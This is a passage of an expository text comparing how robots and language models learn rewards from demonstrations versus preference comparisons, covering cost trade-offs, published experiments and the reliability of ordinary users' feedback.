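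The reward function must also be able to express what the user wants. If the reward is a weight multiplied by the robot's speed, a positive weight makes the highest possible speed best and a negative weight makes the lowest best. Neither can represent an owner who prefers a moderate speed, however many questions they answer. Bıyık found this problem in a version of mini-golf where a robot hit a ball towards eight targets. With a weighted-sum reward, the best shot always landed near a corner of the area the robot could reach, so the robot asked mainly about shots near the edges. A Gaussian process, which is a more flexible model, could represent a favourite target in the middle, but the weighted-sum model learned faster when the true reward was a weighted sum.

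Information about the weights may also not change the robot's behaviour. A robot that doesn't know whether a spill is as bad as a ten-minute delay or a twenty-minute one might carry the cup the same way in either case. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that volume removal and information gain are both meant to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. Bıyık's group has since extended active querying to other goals.

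The calculation also depends on the robot's model of how people answer. If the robot assumes the owner chooses their preferred route 90% of the time, but the owner is distracted and does so only 70% of the time, an answer provides 0.12 bits of information instead of 0.53. The robot will become 90% sure after one answer when it should be 70% sure. Users may also change their minds. Bıyık gives the example of a driver who becomes more aggressive after another car cuts in. A model with fixed weights would treat this change as a mistake.

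Efficient questions can also confuse the person answering them. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports that people often find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. For example, after several questions about speed, a question about tilt may be the most useful one for the robot, but the owner may think the robot ignored the earlier answers.

These limits matter more for language models. The rewards in Bıyık's batch tests had only three to six weights, while a reward model for text can have billions, and nobody can list all the letters a chatbot could write. A developer could reduce the problem to a few attributes, such as length, tone and whether the letter cites a law. Twenty good questions might be enough to learn which letters the tenant prefers. But if the chatbot models the tenant as able to recognise an invented law, it may give a high score to a question the tenant can only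 answer by guessing, and then treat the guess as strong evidence.

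## Cost, effort and results when the two methods are compared

Twenty well-chosen questions may be enough to teach a robot how its owner likes a cup carried, but a few demonstrations might have taught it the same thing in less time. The total effort of reaching a given standard can be written as a cost:

$$C = F + n\,c$$

Here F is what someone spends before the first example, such as an expert's travel, n is the number of examples the system needs, and c is the cost of each one. For comparisons, c is usually low but n is usually high.

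### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert charges 60 dollars an hour and needs five minutes for each demonstration, including the time to put everything back in place. Each demonstration then costs 5 dollars, so ten cost 50 dollars. If the owner takes 30 seconds to compare two routes and values their own time at 20 dollars an hour, each comparison costs about 17 cents. The two methods cost the same if the robot needs ten demonstrations or 300 comparisons. If it needs only 100 comparisons, they cost about 17 dollars. If it needs 1,000, they cost about 167 dollars, more than three times the price of the demonstrations.

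The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change. It rises to 900 comparisons if the expert also charges 100 dollars for travel. It falls to 120 if there is no travel charge but the owner has to wait 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question. If the manufacturer uses the same 150-dollar visit to improve a policy that 1,000 owners share, the demonstrations cost 15 cents per owner, less than a single comparison. But owners can't share the cost this way if each wants the cup carried differently.

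The calculation assumes that both methods reach the same standard. The robot needs more comparisons if the answers are careless and more demonstrations if the movements are clumsy. If every route the robot can show is bad, no number of comparisons will be enough.

Real comparisons can take much longer than 30 seconds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid annotators by the hour to compare summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. The 64,832 comparisons in the training set took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison. Annotators wrote down how they understood each summary before reading the post and choosing between the summaries, because this revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

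Demonstrations can be quick. Vanc and colleagues timed demonstrations on a robot arm and found that they lasted between 17 and 75 seconds on average, depending on the task and the controls. These times exclude practice and failed attempts, but someone comparing two 20-second motions also needs 40 seconds just to watch them.

### Fifteen questions in place of four demonstrations

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) tested whether combining demonstrations with preference comparisons works better than demonstrations alone. Fifteen people, six of them with robotics experience, taught a real robot arm to reach for a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person taught the robot in two sessions, and the order of the sessions varied. In one, they gave five demonstrations with a keyboard, and the robot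 inferred a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The robot learned a policy from each reward function in simulation, then carried out three motions with each policy in a new layout.

Participants thought the robot did the task better after the mixed session, and they would rather use that method again. If people had no real preference, a result this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.0201 for both questions). Participants also rated the robot significantly higher on a seven-point scale for accomplishing the task after the mixed session.

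However, participants did not rate the mixed method as significantly easier (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard and the mixed method required them to use it only once. The 45-second wait for each question may be part of the reason. One participant also found it hard to understand what the questions were about.

The researchers chose the numbers of examples so that a simulated user got similar results with either method. The 15 questions therefore replaced four demonstrations. Waiting for the questions to appear took about 11 minutes. If watching the motions and answering took another 30 seconds per question, the total was almost 19 minutes. Each of the four demonstrations would then have had to take nearly five minutes for the mixture to save time. If the questions had appeared immediately, that threshold would be just under two minutes.

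The demonstration-only robot also failed in an unexpected way, often not even reaching for the goal. All five demonstrations came from the same layout, and in several cases the robot had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout, the block was closer to the robot, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied layouts and a better choice of features would have prevented this. The mixture beat five keyboard demonstrations given in a single layout, mostly by people new to robotics, so it might not beat five varied demonstrations from an expert.

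### What the first demonstration is worth

Simulations by the same group give a rough estimate of how many questions one demonstration can replace. A simulated user gave the robot one demonstration and then answered ten questions. To learn the reward equally well from questions alone, the robot needed 30 on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with an arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 questions respectively.

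At the illustrative rates above, an owner could make ten comparisons in the five minutes a demonstration takes, and the demonstration would replace at least that many in all three tasks. An expert's 5-dollar demonstration would replace comparisons worth only 1.67 to 4.17 dollars. The simulated demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward, so a real owner's first attempt with a keyboard would probably replace fewer comparisons.

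Demonstrations after the first were less useful. Three demonstrations were clearly better than one for landing the spacecraft, but for driving they helped only during the first ten questions or so. On the arm task, three gave worse results than one. The researchers think this is because good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

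The order of demonstrations and questions also matters. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that a robot learns most efficiently if it collects demonstrations before it asks questions. It can then choose questions based on what it has already learned, while the demonstrations would be the same at any time. In simulations with 100 random rewards for each of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm, especially when there were few questions. A real owner might also change the demonstration after seeing what the robot gets wrong, which the proof doesn't account for.

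A demonstration can also serve as an option in the preference questions. In a version that Palan and colleagues tested only in simulation, the user ranks their own demonstration against two new motions, and the top-ranked of the three stays for the next question. This guarantees that each question includes at least one reasonable option, and it helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In the driving simulation with a poor demonstration, the robot learned as much from ten of these questions as from well over 25 ordinary ones.

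### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

People can attend to only a few things at once while they demonstrate. Someone moving a mug past a laptop may keep the mug level and far from the laptop but forget how close it comes to a person at the table. The robot may infer that the distance to the person doesn't matter, or even that a shorter distance is better. If it begins asking questions with this belief, it has to use the first few answers to correct the mistake.

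Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to avoid this by having the robot identify gaps in the demonstrations it was given. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. An earlier method from the same group uses variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the person taught well and which they neglected. A language model judges which features, such as the distance from an apple, are irrelevant to the task.

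The robot then revises its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the laptop, discards what they seemed to show about the person, and assumes that the weight on the apple is close to zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically produces pairs of motions that differ in those features.

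The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the user to focus on that when choosing. The algorithm then has to interpret the answer differently, because the user is no longer judging the whole motion. For motions A and B, it uses

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B)]\right)}$$

Here φ_l is the value of feature l, w_l is its weight, and β_l is how much attention the user gives it. Suppose A gains 2 points of reward by staying further from the person but loses 1 point by passing closer to the laptop. If every β is 1, A leads by 1 point, and the user should choose it 73% of the time. If the user attends only to the person, β for the laptop is 0, so A leads by 2 points and the user should choose it 88% of the time.

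Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes. In one, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove and a person, and in the other it carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, for 20 cases in all. The researchers scored the robot by the true reward of the motions it rated best.

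The edited belief raised this score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active querying from the same demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only set the irrelevant weights close to zero helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. When the method wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence, and the robot began with a worse estimate and needed questions to recover.

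In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but results later declined. The robot kept learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene, using a goal the researchers had assigned rather than their own taste. Each person tried all four combinations of the ordinary or edited belief, with or without an explanation, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. After ten questions, both the edited belief and the explanations had significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present. But the researchers told the algorithm which feature was missing, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect the missing feature on its own.

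Explanations made the questions significantly easier to answer and reduced the overall workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their final rankings showed no clear preference among the four versions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

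The participants saw all the motions in simulation, because arbitrary robot motions are dangerous around people. A safety filter would limit a real robot to acceptable motions, but Merker and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model trained on such data gives too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. Teaching a real robot by comparison may therefore also require a good simulator, which adds to F.

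To compare effort, the researchers took the demonstration scores from an earlier study in which people guided a robot arm by hand to correct its behaviour. Both studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which scores normally run from 0 to 100. Each method was tested by a separate group of 12 people. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.205). With physical demand excluded, the scores were almost the same, at 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but the study found no evidence that they required less thought.

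### Learning from both signals at once

In the methods above, the robot learns from demonstrations first and comparisons second. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead train a single reward model on both throughout. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as the winner of a comparison with everything the system has done so far, and a failed demonstration as the loser. Suppose a robot has made four attempts at a task. If the reward model scores a good demonstration the same as each attempt, the predicted chance that the demonstration is chosen as the best of the five is 20%. If it scores the demonstration 3 points higher than each attempt, the chance is 83%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise this probability.

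LEOPARD, which learns from demonstrations and comparisons at the same time, outperformed the usual method on four simulated tasks. The usual method learns a reward from demonstrations first, then refines it with comparisons. LEOPARD also learned from rankings of the demonstrations, which the usual method could not use, so the test does not show how much of its advantage came from learning from both sources at once.

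Brown and colleagues also tried to compare the signals in similar amounts. They found how many comparisons or demonstrations gave moderately good results on their own, then tested mixtures such as half of each. Good demonstrations alone did best on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking with a four-legged robot. Demonstrations and comparisons together did best on a running task, and a mixture that also included failed demonstrations did best on a simple grid. Good demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well across the tasks. A computer generated all the feedback using the true reward, so the experiments didn't measure how long people would take to give feedback or what mistakes they would make.

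A program can make the comparisons instead of a person. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, start with robot policies that succeed about 40% of the time and record 500 further attempts at each task. A program measures how far each attempt progresses, in the right order, through the stages of an expert demonstration. It then compares pairs of short segments from these attempts and labels the segment with more progress as preferred, discarding pairs where the difference is small. The policy learns directly from these labels with a method similar to DPO.

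The score for each segment has to measure the progress made within it. A robot standing still near the end of a task has a high progress score at every moment, so adding up those scores would rank it above a robot that is making progress. When the program added up the scores, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts at lifting an object. When it instead subtracted the progress at the start of each segment from the progress at the end, success rose to 97%. Across five simulated tasks, the final success rates ranged from 56% to 97%.

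In tests on two tasks, the benefit levelled off once the program had 10 to 20 demonstrations to compare attempts with, although the main experiments used about 120 for most tasks. When a robot can practise safely, this method gets more out of expert demonstrations with little extra effort. But the labels record only which attempt looks more like progress towards the expert's result. If an owner wants the cup carried more slowly than the expert did, someone still has to tell the robot. Luu and colleagues warn that the method may also misjudge tasks where the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it.

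### What each stage added in language models

Two OpenAI projects established the now familiar sequence of training on demonstrations, then on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues started with 123,169 Reddit posts that included summaries written by the posters, and held back about 5% for testing. They fine-tuned language models on the summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons and used them for RLHF. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only on the posters' summaries, 43% of the time.

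In models with 6.7 billion parameters, differences in summary length explained about a third of RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to those by the original authors about 65% of the time.

The demonstrations and comparisons came from different people, so the result does not show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. Reddit users wrote the summaries for their own posts, without pay or guidelines. Annotators with detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback made the comparisons. These comparisons were so expensive to collect that the researchers could not also pay for a similar amount of high-quality demonstrations. Buying more comparisons would have brought modest returns, since doubling the number raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1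 percentage points.

The comparisons had value beyond the original task. Without any training on news summaries, the larger RLHF model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on such summaries. If this happens in other areas too, a developer can spread the cost of comparisons over several tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues measured what comparisons added to demonstrations in InstructGPT. At the largest size, people preferred the final model's answers about 73% of the time over those of the model trained only on demonstrations. The contractors who provided the training data did many of the evaluations, but others who had provided none had similar preferences.

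The second stage also used much more data. In addition to the 13,000 prompts with written answers, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The 73% figure therefore measures what a large second dataset added, and we can't tell from it what the contractors would have achieved by putting the same effort into writing more answers.

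Reinforcement learning also needed more computing power. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), while RLHF took 60, about twelve times as much. Both were small beside the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. However, even 4.9 would be far too much for one tenant's chatbot, so a personal adaptation has to change much less of the model.

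The relevance of demonstrations mattered more than their number. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. People preferred these models' answers over those of the model trained on 13,000 prompts less than 30% of the time. The public collections contained many tasks with short, easily checked answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something.

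In a recent experiment, demonstrations accounted for a much larger share of the improvement. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in the training of other AI models. Each task contained a broken configuration and extracts from log files, and a program graded the answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The researchers trained the model with 1,200 demonstrations, with reinforcement learning that used the program's grades as rewards, or with one followed by the other. The table shows the average scores.

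| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing after training on the demonstrations. For the two most complex types of task, scores rose by 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on the unfamiliar set.

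Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining mistakes were too consistent for their training algorithm to correct. The algorithm compares each answer's grade with the average for a group of eight. If the model makes the same mistake every time, all eight answers get the same grade and there is nothing to reinforce. When they tested the demonstration-trained model three times on each hard task, it got the same grade all three times on 95 of the 160 tasks it had not already mastered.

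This experiment does not contradict the InstructGPT result, because both its demonstrations and its rewards came from a program rather than from people. The program that created each task also supplied a perfect answer at no cost, so later training could not improve on the demonstrations. In Stiennon's project, by contrast, annotators preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written examples, so improvement was possible. The experiment also used only one small model and 60 steps of reinforcement learning, and longer training might have achieved more.

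Perfect answers usually take work to produce outside such an experiment. If an expert needed ten minutes to write each letter to a landlord, 1,200 letters would take 200 hours. A developer might spend that time on a chatbot that serves thousands of tenants, but not on adapting it to one tenant's taste.

### Conditions that favour each method

Demonstrations are usually the better choice when someone can do the task well and the system rarely does it correctly by itself. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, the untrained model gained less than two points on the hard tasks from reinforcement learning alone, even though the program graded every answer correctly. A person comparing that model's answers would mostly have chosen between wrong diagnoses. Demonstrations also suit skills that many users need, because a developer can collect them once and spread the cost across those users.

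Comparisons have the advantage when people can recognise a good result but can't easily produce one. For example, an exhausted owner may struggle to push a heavy robot arm but can still judge its movements, and a reader can tell which of two summaries is clearer but would write a worse one. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging may also be simpler than producing for the system itself, which would let it learn more from limited data.

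Comparisons are also useful when people's actions differ from what they want. Palan and colleagues cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. More demonstrations would not have helped, because even a perfect copy of their driving would have been too aggressive.

Many systems begin with demonstrations because comparisons work best when at least some of the options are good. Most of the answers that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT came from models already trained on written examples. Demonstrations can also set a zero point for the reward scale, which comparisons alone don't provide. Both OpenAI projects shifted their reward models' scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer above the average human example, though those examples might have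 been mediocre.

By release, the developer has often already completed this first stage. A robot that can carry a cup safely may need only a few comparisons to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. If the owner asks for something it has never done, such as pouring from a heavy kettle, one careful demonstration will probably save more time than another ten comparisons.

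## The quality of ordinary users' choices

Preference comparisons save effort only if people's choices are good enough to learn from. Suppose a tenant picks the worse of two letters to a landlord. The tenant may have clicked without reading, may not know enough housing law to recognise the better letter, or may want a different kind of letter from most people. Tenants who answer requests to compare letters may also differ from those who ignore them. These four possibilities can look much the same in the data but need different remedies.

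### What users know and annotators don't

Users know what they asked for and why. A tenant who asks for help writing to a landlord, for example, knows whether the landlord is a friend or a large company and whether an earlier letter went unanswered, while an annotator sees only the prompt. Cai and Li also point out in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that people now ask chatbots about many subjects that hired annotators may not know.

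Giving an outside judge some facts about the user doesn't close this gap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model wrote one answer in each pair with access to nine notes about the person's life and tastes, and the other without them. When the researchers told the model to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other 42%. A language model that read the same notes predicted people's clear preferences only 60% of the time, and it chose personalised answers much more often than they did.

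Users' complaints also contain information that models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the criticised answers, with or without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, a language model judged whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. The test also favours revisions made after seeing the complaint, because it asks whether the revision addresses that complaint.

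The researchers got firmer results by taking 500 good answers and adding four kinds of error to each, one at a time. In this test, complaints raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one, and human checks mostly matched the automatic ones. But the same model added each error and wrote the complaint about it, so the complaints were more reliable than those of real users.

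Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real conversations in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem. When asked which revision was better, another language model chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who replaces users with an AI judge may therefore lose corrections that users are best placed to make. However, a choice between two answers contains less information than a complaint, because it doesn't show what was wrong.

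### How often people agree

Researchers often measure the quality of choices by how often two people make the same one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and *VisionArena* (2024) did this for visitors to public websites who compared the answers of two anonymous models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had experts rank long research reports, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas.

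| What people compared | Who compared it | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (*Chatbot Arena*) | A visitor and an expert | 73–83% |
| | Two experts | 79–90% |
| Answers about images, without ties (*VisionArena*) | A visitor and an expert | 72% |
| | Two experts | 77% |
| Answers about images, with ties | A visitor and an expert | 56% |
| | Two experts | 59% |
| Research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | Two experts | 55% |
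| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | Two annotators | 44% |

In *Chatbot Arena*, visitors to the website agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But people who visit a website to compare chatbots may pay more attention to the answers than a tenant who just wants a letter. The experts also compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so the better answer was probably easier to recognise than it would be between two of today's models.

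The annotators agreed on research ideas only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite ideas in only 10% of cases. In the rest, one preferred an idea and the other judged the two tied. Agreement figures are therefore comparable only if the studies treat ties the same way.

Time and expertise don't guarantee agreement. Experts who ranked research reports in sets of three spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set and earned about $31 an hour, so each ranking cost roughly $25. They agreed only 55% of the time. Hwang and colleagues list other benchmarks of this kind with agreement between 68% and 84%.

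People are also inconsistent when they repeat a choice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 of their choices three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If everyone has a fixed favourite and makes independent mistakes, people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so much of the disagreement in the table may come from inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

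This inconsistency matters less when many people judge the same thing. If five people each pick the better letter 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected choices about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves. The preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. However, this shows only that the result is repeatable. If most people overlook an invented law, the letter that cites it will win in both halves.

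### Spotting careless users

Paid studies can catch careless participants by including questions with known answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed checks, incomplete answer pairs or other abnormal behaviour. A chatbot company can't easily do the same with its users, because they write their own prompts and usually nobody else judges the same two answers.

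Cai and Li propose a check that needs no second opinion. The chatbot shows two answers side by side, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user who reads them should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. The probability of choosing it is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would choose the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (full attention).

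Suppose μ is 0.7 and a tenant chooses the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons. A fully attentive user makes each of those 14 choices with probability 0.7 and each of the other six with probability 0.3, while a coin-flipper makes every choice with probability 0.5. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{6} \approx 5.2$$

The evidence therefore favours full attention over coin-flipping by about 5 to 1, but it barely separates full attention from half attention (η = 0.5), with odds of 1.5 to 1. More choices would make the evidence much stronger, as 35 out of 50 would favour full attention over coin-flipping by about 61 to 1.

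How much to trust the tenant also depends on how common careless users are. If 80% of users are fully attentive and the rest choose at random, a result of 14 out of 20 makes it 95% likely that this tenant is attentive. If only 20% are attentive, the probability is 56%. Cai and Li estimate the mix of users with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess at the mix, uses the guess to estimate each user's attentiveness, updates the mix from those estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

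The algorithm also needs to know μ, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by asking experts to judge a few tens of pairs. This gives only a rough estimate. With 50 pairs and a true μ of 0.7, chance alone could easily move the result by 10 percentage points.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, either on everyone's choices or only on those of the 80% of users estimated to be most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

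| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All users | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | One in five mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| | Attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | One in five mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| | Attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped every time in this test, but careless users were easy to spot. One answer came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the other from a model 14 times smaller, so an attentive user would choose the larger model's answer 98% of the time. Filtering also worked with a more evenly matched pair (μ = 0.74), raising the win rate from 60% to 64%, but it had no effect when both answers came from the same model. A company that uses this method therefore has to show its users some answers that it expects to be worse.

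The method can also mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. It treats users as attentive if their choices follow those of the population, and the tested version assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A tenant who reads every letter closely but often likes the weaker model's blunt style might choose each model ten times. With μ = 0.7, coin-flipping is nearly six times as likely as attentive choice to produce that split, so the company would probably discard this tenant's choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. But the company would need to estimate μ for each group, which is hardest for groups with the rarest tastes.

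### Who gives feedback, and about what

Careful users can still mislead a developer if they are not typical. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, developer forums and a paid survey site. More than three-quarters were between 18 and 34, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data-science tools more than casually before trying ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and people with experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, although both associations were weak.

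In the survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers sought people who had given feedback, so these figures don't show how common feedback is among users in general. The most common main reason for writing comments was to contribute to AI development, and the least common of the listed reasons was social or ethical concerns.

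The age of respondents can affect which model a company thinks is best. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked models separately for different groups of people. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A company that gets its feedback mostly from people under 35 could therefore choose a model that its older users like less.

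People also choose when to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied conversations with Claude, warns that users who click the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group and may mostly rate answers that are notably good or bad. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates dissatisfied users who are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. With a tenfold difference, 71% of the ratings will be negative even if 80% of users are satisfied. Reactions can also be rare, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) calls one chatbot's heart reactions "inherently sparse". Side-by-side comparisons reduce the problem because the company decides when to ask, but users can still ignore the question.

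Users may not report some serious problems through the feedback buttons. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some looked for a reporting link or customer support instead, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting. A company that counts only thumbs-down clicks could therefore underestimate how often its chatbot gives harmful answers.

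Users also give feedback within the conversation, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. Praise was a doubtful signal. In a larger sample, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the chatbot for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

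Training on this feedback had mixed results. Using conversations from one of the collections, the researchers trained Vicuna-7B towards answers that users had praised and away from ones they had criticised. Its score stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test of longer, more complex ones. They also had a stronger model write new answers that took users' complaints into account, and trained Vicuna to reproduce them. This raised its score on the short questions from 6.09 to 6.68, but lowered its score on the complex ones from 26.0 to 24.5. Training on the stronger model's answers to random prompts gave scores of 6.37 on the short questions and 28.9 on the complex ones.

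Liu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on the complex questions because it had learned to guess at unstated wishes, while those questions already stated clearly what the user wanted. The same language model scored both tests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results show that language models used as judges can miss real corrections, but that alone would not explain why scores rose on one test and fell on the other.

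### Choices that require knowledge

A tenant comparing two draft letters to a landlord they know well may still not know which letter states the law correctly. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the disagreement between its visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Collecting more votes cannot correct an error that most people miss. If five tenants choose independently, and each has only a 40% chance of choosing the letter with the correct law, the majority will choose it about 32% of the time.

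Beliefs about a subject can also determine what people find acceptable. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between a cautious medical chatbot and a more interventionist one. More educated participants chose the cautious chatbot 64% of the time, and less educated participants chose it 28% of the time. One participant explained that their doctor always prescribed antibiotics for a fever. These people may have considered their choices carefully, but a chatbot trained on those choices could still give worse medical advice.

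Paying annotators does not necessarily produce reliable judgments. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 paid crowd workers assessed chatbot answers. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the workers disagreed with an AI judge, the researchers tended to side with the AI, and thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly found that, in text labelling, language models agreed with human coders more than crowd workers did (0.33 against 0.20 on the same scale).

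A company could instead ask each person only about what they know. The tenant can judge whether a letter describes the problem correctly and whether it is too aggressive, while a housing lawyer checks the legal claims. This costs more than asking the tenant for one overall choice, but much less than having the lawyer judge everything.

### When a majority outvotes a minority

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone were careful and well informed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that differences between experts can be meaningful, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can hide them. A reward model that gives every answer a single score has to combine these differences, even if its developers haven't thought about how.

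*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80 out of 100 students are well off and each lose 1 point from the mention, while the other 20 each gain 20 points because they learn how to afford college. The average gain is 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant.

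If all the students choose what suits them, however, 80% will choose the answer without the grant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer that mentions the grant then gets a reward 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't. If the chatbot originally mentioned the grant half the time, it will mention it in about one in 1,000 answers after RLHF with β = 0.2.

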